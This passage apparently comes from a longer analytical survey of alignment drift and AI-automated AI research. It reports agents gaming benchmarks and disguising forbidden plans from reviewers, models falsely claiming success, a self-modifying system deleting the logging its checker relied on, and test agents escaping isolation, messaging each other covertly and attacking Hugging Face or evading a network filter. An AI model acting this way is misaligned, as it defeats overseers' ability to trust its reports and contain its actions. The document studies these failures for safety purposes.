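Kaplan instead measures specific dispositions, meaning stable tendencies such as accepting correction or declining power that a task doesn't require. He asks a model the same questions before and after a change, and a second model classifies the answers. Drift is the difference in the share of aligned answers.

The classifier doesn't need to be more capable than the model it judges, because many of its mistakes cancel out. Suppose it labels a share a of the aligned answers as aligned, and also a share b of the misaligned ones. If the true share of aligned answers changes from p₁ to p₂, the measured change is

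(a − b)(p₂ − p₁)

The measured drift averages zero when there is no real drift, however biased the classifier is. Classifier errors make real drift look smaller. If a is 95% and b is 25%, a real fall of 30 points is measured as a fall of 21.

This works only if a and b are the same for both versions. Suppose the true share falls from 95% to 65%, but the new version also makes its misaligned answers more convincing. If b rises from 25% to 60%, the classifier measures a fall of only 9 points. If b rises to 90%, it shows a slight improvement. Kaplan states this condition, which was probably close to true for his models because they were variants of the same model with similar abilities. It is less likely to hold for a self-improving system, because later versions may be better at making bad answers look good.

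Kaplan first checked how much the readings vary when nothing has changed. Forty model configurations answered the self-interest questions twice. In two of the 40 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval wrongly excluded zero, as many as expected by chance. With 30 questions in six wordings each, the method could detect a drift of about 3 points in the most consistent model and 6.5 to 11 points in the others. Most of the noise came from the models' own variability, so asking more questions would reduce it much more than using a better classifier.

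Declines too small to detect from one version to the next can add up, like the small losses that the sealed audit tolerates. Comparing each version with a fixed early one would reveal the total decline if the classifier's errors stayed the same over that longer period.

Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers to create drift of a known strength. The control was a copy trained only on correct answers, which separates the effect of harmful content from the effect of training itself. The experiment did not test self-improvement, because neither model chose its own data and no corrector was involved.

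In a preliminary run across seven dispositions, the share of aligned answers fell by about 18 points for self-interest. A combined score would have hidden this change, because the overall share fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise.

### When reasoning hides the change

Qwen3.5-9B can reason in writing before it answers, and users can switch this off. The setting made a large difference to the results for self-interest:

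| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

The figures are percentage-point changes from the copy trained on correct advice. When 75% of the training advice was harmful, Qwen would have passed a test with reasoning on, but the same weights gave very different answers with reasoning off. Readings of the model's internal activity were consistent with the reasoning-off answers. At that share, a measure associated with power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its value in the model trained entirely on harmful advice.

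Letting the 75% model reason for up to 256 tokens (roughly words or parts of words) hid most of its drift, which fell from 21 points to 5. In a separate run, replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler reduced drift from 23 points to 15, though this effect is less certain. Part of the protection may therefore come from having a reasoning phase, whatever the model writes in it.

Kaplan found little sign that the model was planning bad behaviour and then concealing it. Misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer made up less than 2% of the replies. He suggests that the harmful training, which included no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first. Reasoning may also restore some of the effect of the model's original safety training. Training on harmful answers that include reasoning would help to test the first explanation.

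In a self-modifying system, a small change of settings could therefore bring out drift that has built up unnoticed. An agent that shortens its reasoning to save time might alter its behaviour far more than one would expect from the edit. Auditors can guard against this by testing with reasoning both on and off. They would still need questions that the model can't easily recognise as tests, and Kaplan's questions looked very much like tests to the models that rated them. That did not seem to affect his results, but he did not study models that hide drift deliberately.

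### Signs of a broken link

Short runs can't show whether drift eventually levels off. In the earlier model of accumulating error, suppose old errors grow by 20% a round and each round adds one new error. If a corrector removes 20% of the errors each round, 3.7 remain after five rounds, and the total eventually settles at 20. If it removes 15%, 4.4 remain after five rounds, and the total grows without limit. These two cases would be hard to tell apart from five noisy measurements, and the code models had only five rounds.

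It is also uncertain how drift varies with model size. Small models may drift more than large ones because their safety training is weaker, as in the coding model that refused only 31.3% of malicious requests before it began to train itself. They may also drift in simpler ways, since they are less able to recognise a test or mislead a judge. Refusals fell with the 480-billion-parameter model, so size alone doesn't prevent drift, but that result comes from a single system over three rounds.

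Decoupling requires capability to keep growing, so not every decline counts as decoupling. The models that trained on their own code became so much worse that any developer with a working test would have noticed and gone back to an earlier version. The more worrying cases are those in which a system improves at its task while a corrector becomes less able to correct it. In those cases each link has a characteristic sign, but to see it a developer usually needs to compare the system's own scores with something else, such as a hidden test, a period of more frequent audits, or the code itself.

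| Link | Sign that it has failed | An experiment that showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Scores on the system's own tests stay high while results in use are poor | In the Atari experiments of Guo and colleagues, 15 of 35 programs did worse than random play but scored at least 0.70 on their own tests |
| Skill | The system solves more problems, but its checking barely improves | Wu and Raghunathan trained Qwen3-8B to solve more hard mathematics problems, but its comments on its own solutions helped only slightly more than before |
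| Strength and frequency | Faults build up, and decline when checks become stronger or more frequent | In reinforcement learning with a faulty verifier, Moya and colleagues got 2.2% correct answers without audits and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of the accepted answers |
| Survival | A fault vanishes from the record just after the system edits code that the check depends on | A variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score by removing the code that recorded the markers its checker looked for |

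## Correcting AI research that is done by AI

The companies that build the most capable models now use them to help build the next ones. Removing a corrector to compare the results, as researchers do with small models, would be far riskier with these models. But the companies can measure how much of the research AI does and how fast capability grows, and look for signs that their checks are falling behind.

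### How much faster is the research?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it put the figure at 26% for August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges favour models that make similar errors, so the ratings may overstate Claude's role, although the study tested judgements of answer quality, not of who led a project.

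The index has risen too quickly for anyone to forecast it with confidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and automation is plausibly almost complete by the end of that year. Such forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. If the February figure was 1%, a straight line through it and the August figure reaches 51% in February 2027, while an S-shaped logistic curve through the same points reaches 92%.

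Progress does not necessarily speed up when AI does a larger share of the research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing staff. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

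The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's estimate that this index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

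The bias towards easily verified tasks matters for correction as well as measurement. Developers have good automatic checks for these tasks, so models can improve at them quickly and mistakes are easy to find. A doubling on this index doesn't show that models have improved as much at work that is hard to check, or that anyone would notice if they had become worse at it.

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. If progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The newsletter Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI, replies that running models to write code, design experiments and generate data also takes compute, and that every leading laboratory has greatly increased its spending on this. Both claims can be true, since AI may be doing more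 of the research because the companies can pay for more of it. In that case, money limits the acceleration.

Less formal measures give larger numbers. In Slack polls, users of Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considers this very weak evidence, since people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. In a May review of Anthropic's case on the risks from automated research, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

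Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts instead from Anthropic's report that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. His inference assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. If agents write twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold rise in code is only a fourfold rise in work done. Kwa says that some colleagues disagree with him, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did.

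Even a modest acceleration makes correction harder if checks happen on a fixed schedule. Suppose auditors check once a month and errors grow by 20% between checks. Removing just over a sixth of the errors each time keeps the total bounded. If research speeds up so that each month brings two months' worth of progress, and errors spread in step with it, they grow by 44% between checks and the auditors must remove about 31%. Auditing twice a month would let them keep removing just over a sixth at each check, but only if twice as much auditing is available.

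METR's study was itself an outside check, and it shows that such checks can be strong in some respects and weak in others. METR's staff had informative data and the skill to interpret them, but they could not stop a training run, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

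Access still affected what readers could learn about the speedup. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and called a higher figure plausible. METR used one indicator in the private version to calculate that progress was 1.97 times as fast. Someone with only the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

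### Automated alignment researchers

If AI speeds up work on capability, it might also speed up work on correction. Anthropic has tried this with automated alignment researchers, agents that look for ways to make other models behave as intended. Its April 2026 study concerned weak-to-strong supervision, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker one's labels. The usual score for such work is the performance gap recovered:

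(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on true labels − weak model)

If the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model gets 75% after training on the weak model's labels and 80% after training on true ones, the strong model has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points, or 75% of the gap. This measure gives agents a clear target to improve. But researchers need true labels to calculate it, so they can't do so for problems that nobody can solve, which are the problems the method is meant to supervise models on.

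The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, gave agents the more practical task of reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any of the method's results. The agent then trained the target model for about half an hour.

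A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 therefore closes half of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent can't make up for one neglected benchmark by doing very well on the others. For example, closing 90%, 60% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks gives a score of zero, while closing 50% on each gives 50%, although the ordinary average is 50% in both cases.

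| Behaviour to reduce | Share of the gap closed by the best method | What the hidden test changed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in a reward | 96% | Text-adventure choices between reward and ethics |
| Deception | 82% | A new incentive to deceive |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% | A setting in which the model uses tools |
| Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% | A new family of disguises |
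| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people, new occupations |
| Privacy violations | 57% | A different regulation |
| Seeking power | 41% | New games |
| Making unsupported claims | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Agreeing with a user's mistakes | 26% | Repeated pushback over a conversation |

The agents never saw the hidden tests. On all ten, the method that ranked first on the visible benchmarks did better than no training. For each behaviour, the researchers then picked one of the leading methods by its hidden-test score and tried it on a model up to 4.7 times the size, where the improvement persisted. They also ran Petri, an automated audit in which one model creates situations to provoke bad behaviour in another. The chosen methods improved the audit results for almost every behaviour and conversation length. When agents optimised only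 one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

These checks are good, and better than those in most of the experiments on self-improvement. Agents could work to raise their scores on the visible benchmarks, and the hidden test and the audit could show whether they had improved anything beyond those scores. Still, doing better than an untrained model is a low bar, and by the visible scores, more than half of the gap remained for four of the ten behaviours.

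The test for damage to other abilities was looser. A method failed only if its model became clearly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. Each set had a few hundred questions, so a fall usually had to exceed about 11 to 13 points to count. Instruction-following fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The model that almost completely stopped exploiting rewards also lost 10 points in mathematics. Chance could explain any one of these falls, but it is unlikely to explain why instruction-following fell in all ten models.

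The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, each of whom had up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had random errors of 3 points in their scores, the highest score would be about 8 points too high.

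The researchers also started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, which weakens the case for having people suggest methods once they have decided what to measure. Human ideas may still have helped both groups, since all the agents had read published human research.

In a self-improving system, an AI researcher must also be able to correct models more capable than itself. In a first test of this, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on the Epoch index (158 against 156). After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best resulting model scored 65% on Petri. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 examples.

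This result is promising, but the evidence is weaker than in the main experiment. In that experiment, the agents optimised benchmarks and the researchers used Petri to check the outcome. Here the agent optimised its Petri score directly, so a similar score could mean similar behaviour or a model that has learned to do well in that kind of audit. The agent also started from an early version that had already received some alignment training.

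A monitor confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. Others copied a benchmark's format into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would not recognise it. None of these methods was the one reported for any behaviour. The monitor may have missed other cases, because the model that confirmed the cheating was also the model doing the research and may have the same blind spots in both roles.

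Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge most of these limits. They did not test whether the improvements persist through long training on other tasks, and agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. Another version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

They also expect alignment work to become slower than capability work when failures appear only after days of activity. An agent can make dozens of attempts in 48 hours if a method takes half an hour to train, but only one if each trial takes two days. More researchers could run trials in parallel, but they would still have to wait for a trial to finish before using its result to plan the next.

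### Research that looks right and is wrong

Benchmarks made the August study fairly safe to automate. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the most important parts of alignment research have no such benchmarks. They argue that even without sabotage, agents doing their best could persuade people that a dangerous system is safe.

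The research must eventually produce an estimate of the probability that a new model is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Developers need this estimate before they use the model. It has to be both low and calibrated, so that about 1% of models with an estimated risk of 1% turn out to be scheming. Benchmark scores don't provide this estimate, so somebody has to judge what they imply about situations in which testing the model would be too dangerous.

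Bowkis and colleagues' next premise is that people make this judgement badly. Some tasks have no exact criterion but are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. On others, experts can agree and still be wrong, as nineteenth-century physicists were about the aether, the medium that supposedly carried light. Experts may also agree and be wrong about how far the results of a test on a small, deliberately misaligned model apply to a far more capable one. Agents that learn from human judgements will also learn the errors in them.

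Combining the evidence is just as difficult. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming, and ten studies test for it. Each study is certain to give a reassuring result if the model is not scheming, and has a 50% chance of giving one if it is. If the studies are independent and all ten are reassuring, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose the studies share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, all ten will be reassuring whether or not the model is scheming. The probability is then about 9%, and further studies with the same assumption would barely lower it. Treating the studies as independent would therefore understate the probability by a factor of about ninety, even if each study were sound by its own standards.

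People make all these mistakes without help from AI. Bowkis and colleagues therefore need a further premise, that errors in automated research will be harder to find, and they give five reasons:

- **Selection.** Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they don't.
- **Unfamiliar mistakes.** An agent may name a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal to the model that it is taking a test, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do.
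- **Shared origins.** Agents with the same weights and training data will tend to make the same mistakes.
- **Volume.** Agents produce more studies than people can read carefully, with more hidden connections between them.
- **Arguments beyond human reach.** A solution for a system much more capable than people might depend on concepts that people can't follow.

The August study gives some support to the worry about shared origins. For the problem of agreeing with users' mistakes, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach, and for power-seeking 95% did. Chen, Wen and Kirchner attribute this to the dominant literature, which human researchers read too. But 28 people would probably have brought more varied habits to the work than many copies of one model.

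The evidence for hidden errors is weaker. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These figures show that models misreport their work when they can't do it, and that people can detect the problem when they know the task is impossible. It is much harder to measure how often similar errors go unnoticed in ordinary research, because researchers would have to find the errors before counting them.

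The last premise is that alignment research cannot rely on trial and error. Physicists abandoned the aether because experiments contradicted it. If an overconfident assessment leads developers to release a scheming system, the contradicting evidence may come too late. This premise is convincing for a system whose first serious failure could be catastrophic. It applies less well to current systems, whose failures are often visible and limited, and each of those failures can reveal whether an earlier assessment was too confident. The argument is strongest if dangerous abilities emerge before people have learned enough from these milder failures.

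Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train agents for the hard judgements. Developers could train them on related tasks with known answers, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to designing better ones. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agents learn to predict bad measurements. Alternatively, developers could divide a hard judgement into parts that people can check. Some parts will still require judgement, and current methods have no good way to recombine uncertain answers that depend on one another. One proposal for measuring progress is to give agents finished research projects that they have not seen and whose outcomes are already known.

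### Why keep people in the loop?

In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, the first agent provides evidence that the second is safe, the second does the same for the third, and people do less at each step. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer objects that, under full automation, people would do no more alignment work after building the first such system. Systems that the first one had helped to approve would then have to find any mistakes in its aims or methods.

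Later systems will plausibly be more capable and so better at finding errors of skill, such as a faulty statistical method. But if the first agent has a mistaken idea of what counts as safe, a successor that passes its tests is likely to share it. People outside this chain of systems are useful for catching that mistake, even if they are less capable, because they have not been selected by the same tests.

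Human review is expensive. Chen, Wen and Kirchner give a cost of $4 an hour for running an agent, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding training. Having a person spend half an hour reviewing each of 150 methods would cost $11,250 at the study's rate of $150 an hour. A company will therefore be tempted to have people read only the winning method. This is probably enough to find a fault in that method, but not to see that all 150 neglected the same problem.

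Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones. Since human starting ideas made no difference to the agents' scores, choosing what to measure seems a better use of people's time than suggesting methods. This also keeps the benchmarks under human control. Bowkis and colleagues expect that control to come under pressure, because agents will eventually propose their own measures, and a flaw in one of these will affect all the research that optimises for it.

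The newsletter Hyperdimensional distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology is an important input to making more of itself, from strong recursion, in which it plans and develops its own successor. Railways were weakly recursive because they carried the materials for more railways, but people decided where to build them. The newsletter finds ample evidence of weak recursion in AI and almost none of strong recursion. Similarly, METR's sources at Anthropic said that AI mainly assists researchers, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

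The distinction explains why a ban on using AI in AI research would be too broad. Companies also use models to monitor agents, strengthen security and study alignment, so a ban would weaken some correctors along with the systems they correct. But the distinction is not very sharp in practice, because people may formally approve every step after they have lost the time or skill to reject one. Hyperdimensional calls for humans to control AI development "not just in name but in actual fact". A company could test its reviewers by adding known faults to the work they are asked to approve and counting how many they catch.

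### What oversight missed

Many of these safeguards depend on reading what a model writes as it reasons. In September 2026, OpenAI found that its newest model's reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning that a reader can learn less from it about what the model is doing. Developers could therefore lose evidence that a model's actions don't provide. In the August study, for example, one agent resubmitted an unchanged model, which could have been either good practice, to replicate its result, or a gamble on a better score. Its written reasoning showed that it was gambling, because it described the resubmission as a lottery.

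If written reasoning becomes less informative, monitors have to rely more on agents' actions, which can be hard to follow when many agents work at once. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible on 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

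METR's independent investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Nobody stopped the test in time, although the traffic showed that the isolation had failed. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

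More skilful reviewers would not have helped much if they read the messages only after the attack. The company lacked good evidence, since it mistakenly believed isolation was in place, and it responded too slowly. The failure also happened during an evaluation. An agent skilled enough to pass a dangerous test may also be skilled enough to do damage while taking it, yet developers often treat testing as the safe stage before release.

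### Slowing capability to let correction catch up

A developer whose checks are too slow can improve the checks or slow the system down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow its work on capabilities so that safety measures could catch up. Slowing down helps because fewer changes are made between corrections, provided that audits stay on the same schedule.

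After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for deployment for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

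A pause helps correction catch up only if work on correction continues during it. The September pause stopped evaluations as well as training, and Anthropic's halt affected outside testers. Both decisions were reasonable because evaluations had become dangerous, but they left less new evidence about how the models behave. Developers can still use the time to repair isolation, read old records and build better monitors, but if they only wait, they will face the same problem when training resumes.

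The conditions for resuming are as important as the length of the pause. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, the Associated Press reported. That condition is sensible, but OpenAI decides when it has met it, and has to weigh a longer pause against the risk of falling behind. An outside evaluator could hold OpenAI to a more specific condition, such as requiring monitors to detect a set share of simulated escapes within a few minutes.

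It can also be hard to tell whether a company has reached a fixed threshold. Hyperdimensional reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks it already has. When plausible figures for overall acceleration range from 1.3 to 3, a company and its evaluators can disagree in good faith for months about whether a safeguard should apply. It would be safer to prepare the safeguard for the upper end of the range.

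OpenAI has also proposed writing safety cases during training. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers have mostly thought of it as something to finish before release, but agents can now reach outside systems while they are still being trained or tested, so a case written only at release comes too late. Writing a new version at several points during training would also show which claims had changed.

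Such a case is open to the objections of Bowkis and colleagues if it has to show that a model has no hidden aims. It can start with more limited claims, such as that an agent can't reach the internet, that a person can stop the run within a minute, and that the monitor runs on a machine the agent can't alter. Engineers can test each of these without determining what the agent is trying to do, though they would have to think of the ways it might get out.
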